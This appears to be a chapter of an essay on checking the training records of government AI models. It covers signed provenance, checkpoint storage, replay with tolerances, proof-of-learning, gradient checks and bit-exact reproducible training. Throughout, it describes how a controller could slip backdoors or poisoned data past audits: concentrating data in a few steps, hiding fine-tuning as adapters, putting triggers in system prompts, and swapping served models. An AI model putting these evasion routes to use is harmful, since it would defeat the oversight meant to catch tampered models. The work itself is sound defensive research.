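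*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that computes a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the data at every update and adds it to a signed chain. For a model of 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19 percent and raised memory use by at most 11 percent. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate a scrambled signing program. That may be a reasonable assumption about a university laboratory, but a state controller could assign a team of specialists to defeat the program.

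### Valid records of poisoned runs

All these systems share a weakness. Cesarano and Monperrus object that signed records shift trust from the model to whoever signs. An attacker who controls the training environment, or the system that signs for it, can produce valid provenance for a poisoned run. This kind of attack has already happened with ordinary software. In early 2026, attackers compromised the system that builds LiteLLM, an open-source package, and published a backdoored release whose signatures were valid because the legitimate system had made them.

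If a program builds identically from the same source code every time, an outsider can check for tampering by building it again and comparing hashes. Training a model on ordinary settings rarely produces the same bits twice, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore suggest using hashes to check the steps that do repeat exactly, such as preparing data and converting files. Only the training itself would then need other methods.

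The objection is more serious for a state program, because the controller does not have to break in. AIBoMGen depends on a platform that is neutral between the developer and the reader, and Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a government consumer agency might back that platform. When the government is the developer, the agency may answer to the same controller. They also acknowledge that well-formed but poisoned data would pass their checks, and that a stolen key would undermine the signatures.

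Signed statements still make a false record harder to produce if different people have to sign for the data, the training and the tests. The controller would need each signer's help or control of their key. Each signature also identifies someone a later inquiry can question.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Checkpoints take up far more space than anything else in the transcript. A common training method stores three numbers of 4 bytes for each parameter: the weight and two running averages. That makes 12 bytes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe software for models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters that likewise saves each weight as a 4-byte number. *TierCheck* (2026) arrives at 14 bytes because it adds a 2-byte working copy of each weight. For the fictional program at 12 bytes,

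10^12 parameters × 12 bytes = 12 terabytes per checkpoint

12 terabytes × 1,000 checkpoints = 12 petabytes

One copy would fill 500 hard drives of 24 terabytes each. The drives would be a real expense, but probably a small one compared with the chips needed to train a model of this size. The training documents, at an average of 4 kilobytes each, need about 4.4 terabytes, little more than a third of one checkpoint, so there is little technical reason to discard them.

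Banerjee and Aarne consider a much fuller record that includes the weights, optimizer state, gradients and data of every step. They expect it to cause major storage bottlenecks. In the fictional program, the weights and optimizer state alone would take up 1.2 exabytes, or 50,000 drives.

Compression is of limited help. *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) stores each checkpoint as its exact difference from the previous one. This reduced the weights to between 47 and 79 percent of their original size in pretraining, and to about 4.5 percent in one reinforcement-learning run. The pretraining figures for weights stored in 4 bytes were 71 and 79 percent. The tests did not include optimizer state, which makes up two thirds of the fictional checkpoints. If only the weights shrank, to 71 or 79 percent of their size, the 12 petabytes would become about 11. The reviewer would also need an unbroken series,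 since losing one difference would make the following checkpoints unreadable up to the next complete copy. Storing the numbers less precisely saves more space, but the result no longer matches the hash in the log.

A program that kept only the hashes would need little storage, about 32 kilobytes for a thousand of them, but it could not restore a missing checkpoint from its hash. The reviewer could then not repeat the training from that point, or question the model from before and after a suspicious stage to find out when a behavior appeared.

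Keeping every tenth checkpoint is a better compromise. It takes 1.2 petabytes, and the reviewer would have to repeat 1,000 steps instead of 100 to get from one saved checkpoint to the next. The program should still keep the checkpoints at the start and end of each stage, and all those from fine-tuning, where a few hundred steps can change a model's behavior. It also has to keep them for a long time, because a new government may ask about a run from ten years ago, while Shavit's inspectors would look for violations in the past few months.

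### Models begun by a contractor

The fictional program trained its model from random weights, but many governments will start from a company's finished model, as in the Pentagon's plan for military versions of commercial models. The state's transcript then covers only the training that the state adds. It may be perfect from the first classified document onwards and still not show how the contractor produced the trillion weights that the state started from.

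*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) documents further training of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team produced a provenance file, called a manifest, at each of five stages, from continued pretraining to deployment and evaluation. They stored copies of each manifest beside the files it described and in a central registry. These records are useful, but they don't cover the training DeepSeek had already done.

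Examining the inherited weights recovers only part of the missing history. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests from the weights alone whether one model descends from another, and notes that models already released lack the transcripts that stronger methods need. A reviewer might use such a test to check that the contractor delivered a descendant of the model it named, but she still would not know what data went into the delivered model.

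The contractor may have reasons to withhold its transcript. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, fear of liability and data licenses that forbid disclosure, and they expect that some disclosure will come only through regulation or contracts. As a large customer, a government could demand that the contractor log hashes of its transcript during training and deposit the contents with a third party, to be opened in an inquiry. If the model has already been trained, the contractor can only commit to the account it gives now. The controller may also prefer a contract without such a clause, because it could then blame problems on the unrecorded early stages.

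The contractor and the state should both sign the hash of the delivered weights, and the state should keep a copy of the weights. If someone later discovers a hidden behavior, the reviewer can test the delivered model for it. Finding it there would point to the contractor's stage. Its absence would be weaker evidence against the state, because the reviewer might not know the right trigger, or later training might have brought out a tendency already present.

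### Matching the model in use to the record

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that operators regularly hash the weights on their servers and compare the result with a reference hash. This is simple if the servers run the final checkpoint, but they often run a converted version. Quantization, for example, stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, which completely changes the file's hash. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people authorize each deployment and that a log record who approved it, after which tests, and for what intended behavior.

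Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantized models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting the same file, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment. Even for four repositories with unusually good documentation, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested from the published information. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of eight target files came out identical on one common type of processor and five on another.

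A state program could avoid most of this trouble by logging the conversion as one more training stage, with its code, settings, compiler and any calibration data. The reviewer would then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. An exact match matters because Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit could escape a statistical comparison. The program should also test the converted model, because someone could prepare the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful file, and repeating the conversion would not expose this.

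The weights are also only one part of the system that officials use. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that the serving software combines with the base model. In the fictional program, the team that secretly fine-tuned the model after step 100,000 could save its work as an adapter, and the base model's hash would still match. A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious one could contain the trigger for a backdoor, so a model that behaved well in every test would misbehave in use. Tools and searchable document collections also affect the answers, and the collections may change daily.

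A signature over the weights alone does not cover the templates, settings, prompts and adapters used with them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings around a model, and finds that signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use prevents the attack. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a similar list for complete AI systems, which would specify the exact version of every part and which adapter belongs to which base model. The controller can still sign a harmful bundle, but the record will then include the harmful prompt or adapter.

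One deployment record a day may not be enough, because routing rules can send some requests to a different model. A controller could divert only one ministry's questions. Cesarano and Monperrus propose labelling every response with the versions of the model, prompt, document collection, filters and sampling settings that produced it. Storing a hash for each of these five would take 160 bytes per response, or 160 megabytes a day for a million responses. Sharif goes further in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard, and proposes signing each output. According to the draft, no system in production yet ties outputs to specific model versions and training data.

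However, the controller's servers would write these labels and could put the recorded model's hash on another model's answers. Asking a server to hash its weights with a fresh random number prevents it from reusing an old reply, but proves only that it has access to the right weights. It could keep the recorded model on disk for such checks and use another model to answer officials. A reviewer with a saved question, the complete settings and the recorded model could rerun the question on her own computer and compare the answers. Hardware might cause small differences, but if the recorded model consistently gave a balanced summary where the official had received a flattering one, she would have good reason to suspect a substitution.

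## Testing whether a record is true and complete by replaying parts of training

A program can log and sign a false transcript as easily as a true one, but making false data lead to the right checkpoints is much harder. A reviewer can therefore use a test called replay, which shows whether the declared data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next. In the fictional program, she would load checkpoint 411 and run the recorded code on the 1.07 million documents listed for the next 100 steps, in the listed order. If the record is true, she should arrive at checkpoint 412.

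Replay can also help reveal that someone deleted harmful documents from the list of training data years after training, even if no outsider holds a hash of the original list. Training on the edited list would no longer reproduce the saved checkpoints. To make the files agree again, the controller would have to repeat the training from the first edited interval onwards, which would produce a different model from the one in service.

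The reviewer needs computers that can hold a 12-terabyte checkpoint and train from it. The program's own machines took 2 hours and 24 minutes for one interval. If she has to borrow those machines, the controller's staff will be testing their own record.

### Why replay needs a tolerance

Computers round the numbers they use in training, so the order of an addition can change its result. A 4-byte floating-point number can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the odd number between them. If a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then adds another 1, it rounds back to 16,777,216 each time. If it adds the two ones together first, it gets 16,777,218. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, divide long sums among many small units and do not always add the partial sums in the same order. *TAO* (2025) describes a way to check neural network calculations despite such differences.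 It also mentions other causes, such as software that merges several operations into one and variation in how the chip schedules its work.

Differences between two training runs are tiny at first, but they can grow because each step builds on the previous one. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, explain that two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of data can end with vastly different weights if they use different GPUs. A reviewer who repeated the whole run would therefore learn little from a mismatch at the end. She has to replay short segments from saved checkpoints, so that the differences have little time to grow, and then decide how large a difference to accept.

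One way to measure the difference, which Nguyen and colleagues use in *SciCheck*, is

e = d(R, B) / d(R, A)

Here A is the checkpoint at the start of the interval, B the recorded checkpoint at its end, R the reviewer's own result, and d the distance between two sets of weights. The error, e, is 0 if B matches R exactly. If the staff never ran the interval and saved the same checkpoint twice, B equals A and e is 1. The reviewer accepts the interval if e is below a tolerance, δ, which she sets by replaying intervals she knows were recorded honestly.

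A falsified interval can pass if the tolerance is loose. For one type of image network, Nguyen and colleagues had to set the tolerance, δ, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.84 because honest replays varied so much. In one test, the trainer had stopped after 35 of an interval's 50 steps and made up the rest. The check accepted the interval because the error, 0.58, was below the tolerance of 0.65. Small amounts of altered data might be even easier to miss, because they move the weights less than skipping 15 steps does.

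### Proof-of-learning

The first method built on replay, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), was meant for disputes over stolen models. The owner saves the weights at regular intervals during training, together with the order of the data and the settings, and a verifier replays some of the intervals. Training produces all of this anyway, but a thief has only the final weights and would need to invent a path that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computing as training, so forging a record would save no computing.

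They set the tolerance at about a hundredth of the typical distance between two models trained separately in the same way. To save computation, their verifier checked only the one or two largest changes to the model in each pass through the data, because all the forgeries they had tried contained conspicuous jumps.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included most of the method's original researchers, showed that false transcripts could pass the check with a fraction of the computation needed for honest training. They concluded that proving such a check robust requires a better theory of how training works, partly because nobody can say precisely how much of the difference between a record and its replay is noise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version as an unsolved problem.

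Proof-of-learning is also designed to stop the wrong kind of forger for a state program. It needs to defeat only forgers who want to spend less than honest training would cost. The controller of a state program can afford to spend more, already has every true checkpoint, and wants to hide what went into the model. Showing that forgery saves no money therefore gives a reviewer little reassurance.

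### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues took up this harder problem in 2023. They defined Proof-of-Training-Data as a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights, and that withstands any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. They tested their own protocol against the attacks they knew of, but they do not claim to have proved that it withstands every such forger.

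Their first tool ties the random choices in a run to its data. The trainer hashes every document and calculates a seed:

s = H( H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ r )

where d1 to dn are the documents and r is a short random number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator then turns s into both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document gives an unrelated seed, and with it a different start and a different order. A controller who has finished training therefore can't look for a more innocent dataset that happens to lead to the same model, because every dataset it tries comes with its own random start and order.

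The second tool is a cheap test for every checkpoint. A model briefly fits the documents it has just seen better than others, and the effect fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint, Choi and colleagues measure

M(d) = average error on held-out documents − error on d

If the record is true, M should on average be highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on those documents. The held-out documents come from the end of the random order, so the trainer cannot pick them. The verifier needs to test only a sample from each interval. Testing 1 percent of the documents adds about 1.3 percent to the computation used in the original run, and the verifier can then replay only the intervals that look suspicious.

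The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. The test detected fake checkpoints made by averaging two real ones. It also detected a transcript that joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data supposedly used before the join. It could distinguish an honest interval from one in which the trainer had secretly left out only 5 percent of the data. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, though it seemed weaker towards the end of training.

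The memorization test does not detect added data, which is what a reviewer of a state model would most want to find. She can check only documents she knows about, and a controller who added harmful ones would leave them off the list. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more data to one interval, the test showed nothing unusual. The weights did move unusually far in that interval, and they did the same when the addition was only 5 percent but of a different kind (program code among web pages). Replaying the interval would then confirm the suspicion. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few intervals would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

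It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training and so can't determine the seed. If the program logged the model's attempts and scores, a reviewer could still replay the weight changes that followed, but she would have to check separately that the attempts came from the model as it was at that point in training.

### How much to replay

Replaying the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so in practice the reviewer replays a random sample. Suppose she replays each step with probability p, and k of the steps are false. The chance that she misses a given false step is 1 − p. If she draws the steps independently, the chance that she misses all of them is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that she catches at least one is

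1 − (1 − p)^k

An auditor who replays 1 percent of the training steps, chosen at random, has a 1 percent chance of catching a single false step, about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps, and about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300. She would have to replay 95 percent of the run to have a 95 percent chance of catching a single false step.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes every false step she replays. If she recognizes only a share q of them because the others fall within the tolerance, p becomes p × q. With q at one half, the chance of catching at least one of 100 false steps falls from 63 to 39 percent. The trainer must also be unable to predict which steps she will draw. A reviewer who arrives years later can draw her own sample of steps if the checkpoints still exist.

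In *SciCheck*, Nguyen and colleagues measured how well such sampling works. Their verifier drew 10 intervals of 50 steps from the training of each small network. When the trainer had invented the last 10 percent of the run, the chance that all 10 draws would land on genuine intervals was at most 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The verifier accepted between 31 and 47 percent of these runs, depending on the type of network. It accepted 2 to 4 percent of runs when 30 percent of the run was invented, and none when half was. Drawing 29 intervals would raise the detection rate for a run with 10 percent invented to 95 percent.

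*SciCheck* also uses a statistical judge, which compares summary figures from each training step with those from the verifier's own run. The judge detected none of the invented stretches when the trainer filled them with slightly altered figures from genuine training. It was also the most demanding part of the check, because the verifier had to train a reference model. A complete verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, while replaying the sampled intervals took less than 1.5 seconds.

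*SciCheck* rejected every run in which the trainer had mislabelled data or tampered with the weight changes. But these attacks altered every step, so replaying any selection of intervals would have exposed them. A trainer who tampered with a single interval, for example to plant a backdoor, would be caught only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

A more sensitive comparison would help with the intervals the reviewer does replay. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the slopes from which the computer calculates each change to the weights, because some common training settings shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights. After replaying an interval, the reviewer computes the next gradient twice on the same batch, once from the recorded checkpoint and once from the replayed one. The reviewer then compares the whole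 spread of differences, from smallest to largest, with a boundary measured in advance on honest replays, because a single distance can hide a large change in a few weights.

Su and colleagues measured the differences between honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and set the check's tolerance at three times that level. They then let an attacker who knew the rule push the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. Without any check, the attack on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 86 percent of cases. It succeeded just as often under the memorization test from Proof-of-Training-Data, but never under the gradient check.

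The figures from the same experiments show the share of attacks that succeeded while staying within a tolerance based on weight distance, as the replayed stretch gets longer.

| Model | 1 step | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column applies to the fictional program, which saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, although nobody has made such measurements on a model with a trillion parameters. The gradient check stopped every attack at all three lengths. In another test, the trainer changed one word fragment in the input to a text model, and the differences were typically hundreds of times larger than the boundary. Ordinary performance tests could not replace these checks, because the accuracy of two models had changed by less than a tenth of a percentage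 point after ten successful manipulations.

These results hold only for intervals that the verifier opens, so the sampling formula still limits the method. The check also wrongly rejected up to 0.43 percent of honest steps when the boundary was at its original, stricter level. At that rate, a reviewer who replayed a thousand intervals would expect about four false alarms, so a single mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove fraud.

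*OVIG* estimates that having a committee of five replay a twentieth of the intervals adds 14.3 percent to the cost of training. The estimate comes from training a 25-million-parameter part of Qwen3-4B with a simple method that keeps no optimizer state, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state. They also assume that most of the committee is honest and that the trainer cares about money, since a trainer who fails the check loses a deposit. In their example, a deposit of roughly $500 made cheating unprofitable, but that amount would do little to deter a head of government who wanted a loyal model.

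### Fingerprints at every step

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, describes a system by Liu and Sharma that checks steps during the training run itself. At each update, the system records fingerprints of the data batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the change. It then calculates, from a hash of everything recorded so far, whether to test that step, so the trainer has to commit to each step before finding out whether the system will replay it. In the experiments, it tested about 1 percent of steps by running the declared update again on the same machine.

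Hashing the full weights at every step would take too long, so the system uses a smaller summary, called a sketch. It multiplies each table of weights W by a fixed, narrow table of random numbers Q:

sketch = W × Q

If Q has l columns, any change to a row of W that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row. An attacker therefore can't change just a few weights without changing the sketch, and a broader change is easier to find by checking weights at random. The sketch also lets a verifier match a saved checkpoint to the record later.

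The system stores a hash of every short run of word fragments in the training data. If a former employee produces a document and says that the program trained on it, the reviewer can check whether its passages appear in the record. This would let the reviewer prove that a document was not used, which an ordinary Merkle tree does not allow, at least for the training steps that the record covers.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest, split between two GPUs, it added at most 19 percent to training time and 11 percent to memory use. In the detection tests, the trainer replaced declared data with other data, added undeclared data, or left declared data out. The system caught all three with near certainty when the changes were large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. The method of Choi and colleagues did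 not reliably detect added data. A simpler scheme that copies the full training state out of the GPU and replays random steps slowed training far more. An attacker who knew the sketch and optimized against it could not noticeably change a model's outputs without being caught.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Liu and Sharma prove a bound on the chance that a false step goes undetected. The bound covers the worst case, in which the sketch misses a change completely and the system can find it only by checking one weight chosen at random from the whole model. The guaranteed chance of catching a false step is therefore far below the 1 percent given by the simple formula, though the experiments came close to that formula.

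Several assumptions are harder to accept when a state trains the model than when an academic laboratory does. One is that the trainer cannot forge the sealed program that signs the record. Liu and Sharma had an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, attack the seal for eight hours without success, but they do not claim that the seal is fully secure.

The trainer gets only one attempt for each fresh number from the verifier, and an abandoned run counts as a failure. Without that rule, a trainer whose run contained 300 false steps could start again whenever the random checks caught one, and would pass after about 20 attempts on average. But hardware failures also interrupt large honest runs, so someone outside the program would have to judge which restarts were legitimate.

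Finally, the record doesn't cover the starting weights. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has those weights and would notice anything improper by inspecting them. The low detection rates in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* suggest that a reviewer who can only query the starting model might miss something improper.

### When the altered data is not spread out

The detection tests in *Training Witnesses* spread the altered data evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for random sampling because a fixed amount of data then touches as many steps as possible. Suppose the controller of the fictional program adds 250 undeclared documents, one in each of 250 steps. Testing 1 percent of steps catches at least one of them about 92 percent of the time. If the same documents are concentrated in 10 steps, the chance is just under 10 percent, and if they are all in one step,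 it is 1 percent. One step could easily hold all 250, because each step uses about 10,700 documents.

A similar problem arises when the reviewer replays whole intervals. If she replays 10 of the 1,000 intervals, chosen at random, and all 100 false steps are in one interval, she has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding them, because she will replay either all of them or none.

A backdoor planted so briefly might not survive much further training, so a controller could plant it near the end. The reviewer should therefore replay the last part of pretraining and all of the recorded fine-tuning, and only sample the rest. Replaying the last 1,000 steps would take the program's machines a day. She should also replay any intervals where the weights moved unusually far or where a witness reports something odd. For a model at the center of a constitutional dispute, a court might even order a replay of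 all 1,000 intervals. That would take 100 days on the original machines, but the intervals can run in parallel, and computing may be cheaper by then.

### Training before the start or after the end

Replay tests only what the record contains. If someone secretly fine-tunes the model after step 100,000 and leaves that stage out of the record, every recorded interval is still genuine. Every replay therefore succeeds, even if the reviewer repeats the whole recorded run.

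The beginning of a training run is easier to verify than the end. If the program generated its starting weights from a recorded seed, the reviewer can regenerate them and compare hashes. A match shows that the starting weights had no earlier training, because the generator would not produce trained weights. This check works only for a model that began from random weights, not for one that began as a contractor's model.

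The intervals must also form one continuous training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a record could present pieces of different runs as consecutive parts of one. *SciCheck*, as described, does not rule this out, so a trainer could submit honest intervals from one run with the final model of another. *OVIG* requires that each interval start from the committed checkpoint where the previous one ended, that the first checkpoint match the declared start, and that the last match the delivered model. These checks need only hashes, so a program has no good reason to omit them.

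With those checks in place, the reviewer can investigate what happened after step 100,000 by examining the model in use. The extra fine-tuning changed the weights, so the model on the servers no longer matches the last recorded checkpoint. If the controller claims that the difference comes from converting the model to a smaller format, the reviewer can repeat the conversion to check. If the staff name the fine-tuned model as the final checkpoint, the record of the last interval becomes false, and replaying that interval should expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* states the underlying rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. However, the reviewer must be able to obtain the model that officials actually used. If the controller deleted its weights before she arrived, she has nothing to compare with the record.

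She would then need evidence about the machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator declares every job its data centers ran and shows that those jobs used the centers' full capacity. If no capacity is left over, no undeclared training took place there. This method is more convincing for ruling out a large training run than for ruling out fine-tuning. In the fictional program, 300 extra steps would take at most 7 hours and 12 minutes, or 0.3 percent of the main run, so the accounts would need a smaller margin of error than that to reveal them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. They therefore do more work than the declared job requires, and an operator could hide other work in the difference. The team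 might also use computers that appear in no account.

Measurements from outside the chip could help detect undeclared training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single GPU and recorded how much current the GPU drew while idle or answering requests. Software trained only on these normal patterns then flagged anything that differed from them. It detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Such a sensor could show that somebody had restarted training after its declared end, when the government's servers should only be answering questions.

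The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. At the same false alarm rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 114 false alarms an hour, which investigators would need a way to sort through. The method also requires recordings that contain only normal work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making those recordings, the detector can treat training as normal and then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Someone outside the program would have to control the sensors and supervise the recordings from the start, because a reviewer who arrives years later cannot measure the electrical current that a past training run drew.

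When the controller orders the record-keeping to stop at step 60,000, the reviewer at least knows where the gap begins. The staff may later hand over what they say is the data for the other 40,000 steps. If they saved no checkpoints in the gap, the reviewer would have to replay it all in one run, and rounding differences could grow over all 40,000 steps. Replaying even an honest account might then produce different weights from the finished model's, unless the program had set up its training to give exactly the same result every time.

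## Training runs that can be reproduced bit for bit

If a program fixes the order of every calculation before training starts, a faithful replay produces exactly the recorded weights. The reviewer can then hash her result and compare it with the logged hash, without allowing for small numerical differences. Even a single wrong bit shows that the declared run differs somewhere from the real one.

Most AI software already has a deterministic mode, in which the same computation gives the same result every time on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from bitwise reproducibility, which means that different kinds of hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a laptop's processor, also produce the same bits. With only deterministic mode, a reviewer of a state program would need the program's own computers, which the controller's staff run, or identical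 ones, which may be hard to find ten years later. Bitwise reproducibility would let her use hardware that the controller has never touched.

### Why the same calculation gives different bits

The order of an addition affects its rounded result much sooner with the 2-byte numbers that AI chips often use for speed than with 4-byte numbers. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

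(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 1

65504 + ((−65504) + 1) = 0

The inner sum in the second line should be −65,503. But in that range the 2-byte format can only represent numbers that are 32 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. The chip's design often determines the order of the additions. In another example from Badash and colleagues, a short multiplication with a correct answer of 0.002 gives 0.0020 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0 on another.

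Most of the work of training is matrix multiplication, and every matrix multiplication contains many such sums. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, a software library that always adds in the same order. The chip can still calculate the entries of the output matrix in parallel, because they don't depend on each other, but it has to add the products within each entry one after another.

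Even when the order of addition is fixed, results can differ because many chips have two ways to calculate a × b + c. They can do it as one fused operation and round once, or multiply first and round twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 if the chip rounds once and 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61. The software that translates programs for each chip chooses between the two methods, so RepOps forces it to keep the multiplication and addition separate.

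Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Donaghy and colleagues made every chip replace them with zero, because results can match exactly only if all the hardware is limited to what the least capable device supports.

Random numbers are a larger problem, since two chips given the same seed can produce entirely different sequences. The version of RepOps used for Open-1B calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the numbers are the same regardless of which chip does the work or how many chips share it.

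The order of the data can also change with the number of GPUs, because ordinary software distributes documents differently across a larger cluster. Donaghy and colleagues instead define one fixed sequence of text passages. With 48 GPUs, each GPU takes every 48th passage.

Finally, the GPUs have to combine their gradients at every step, and standard communication software may add them in an order that depends on the network. Open-1B's software adds the gradients within each machine in a fixed order, then combines the machines' totals in fixed pairs. It turns the total into an average by multiplying by a precomputed fraction rather than dividing, because chips round divisions differently.

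### The Open-1B run

Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the method because it launched a token sale in December 2025 for a network that trades AI computing and relies on deterministic verification. To demonstrate the method, they trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens (word fragments), using six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. The run took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them in active training, and consisted of 80,957 steps. The software hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

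Engineering problems interrupted the run, so the team completed it in seven segments. Each restart repeated some steps from an earlier checkpoint, and the team compared the new hashes with the originals. In a state program, the same comparison would help an outsider judge whether an interruption was innocent, because an honest restart must reproduce the hashes of the repeated steps.

The team published the dataset, the checkpoints and an audit program. To check a step, an auditor's computer calculates the gradients for each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the batch in turn and adds them up in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights and compares their hash with the published one. The program keeps only a few partial sums in memory at a time and can move idle ones to disk, so it runs on consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

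Such an audit would take a single H100 about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run, at the speed the team measured on one machine. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check different steps and together cover all of them. Because the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor checking the 50th step after a checkpoint must first calculate the 49 before it. The auditors would probably divide the run into its 810 intervals between checkpoints, most of which would take one H100 about a day.

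### The cost of exact reproduction

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with PyTorch, the standard training software, on the same model design and data. The figures are tokens processed per second.

| Software | One machine | Six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

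Open-1B used mostly 8-bit arithmetic. Without hashing, its reproducible software was 6.8 times slower than standard software on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The gap was smaller on six machines because a slow network reduced the standard software's speed more, so it might be wider on a better network. At equal precision, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower on one machine. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, making the actual setup 6.7 times slower than standard software on six machines. The team expects to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

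These slowdowns are much larger than the one Arun and colleagues found earlier. In their test, reproducible training of a billion-parameter model took 67 percent longer than standard training on one type of GPU. They used 32-bit numbers, which probably benefit less from the special circuits that make standard 16-bit training so fast.

Open-1B also averaged lower on a set of benchmarks than OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size trained on ten times as many tokens, scoring 25.4 against 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the shorter training to slow software and limited resources, so the comparison doesn't show that reproducible arithmetic makes a model worse. The 8-bit arithmetic may have done some harm, however. When the team trained the same design with standard 16-bit software, the two models' final errors differed by about 0.2 on the usual scale. Open-1B's error on held-out text fell by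 the same amount between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens.

### What the final hash can prove

According to Donaghy and colleagues, the whole run produces a single hash that "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". But the hash is evidence about the training only after auditors have replayed the steps that lead to it, because a trainer who had secretly added data could just as easily publish the hash of the resulting weights.

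If honest auditors have replayed every step and every hash matches, the run cannot have included even one undeclared document, because each step begins with the weights that the previous one produced. Replay with a tolerance could not establish this, even if the reviewer repeated the entire run. Cesarano and Monperrus object that hashes cannot verify training because it rarely repeats exactly. Their objection still applies to training with standard software, even for models with published data and recipes, such as the public-sector model Apertus. Open-1B shows that exact repetition is possible but expensive.

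A partial audit is weaker because it can miss alterations in the intervals it doesn't sample. The auditors' honesty also matters. An auditor could copy the published hash and report a match without rerunning the training, and a dishonest trainer could volunteer under another name to audit the interval it had altered. To prevent this, a program could assign intervals at random, give each to several auditors and withhold its own hashes until they have reported theirs. It would have to publish salted commitments to its hashes beforehand so that it could not change them later.

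A mismatch does not prove fraud. A faulty chip may have made an error during the original run, and an exact comparison would detect that error as readily as a false record. Several independent replays that agree with each other but not with the record would rule out a fault on the auditors' side.

Open-1B's audit covers only pretraining. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples uses the same kinds of calculation, so the method should be fairly easy to extend to it. In reinforcement learning, an auditor could in principle regenerate every attempt the model made, because the arithmetic and the random numbers would be the same. The auditor could then confirm that the logged attempts came from the model, which ordinary replay doesn't allow. But if the model used a website or a live tool during an attempt, the auditor would still need a log of the replies.

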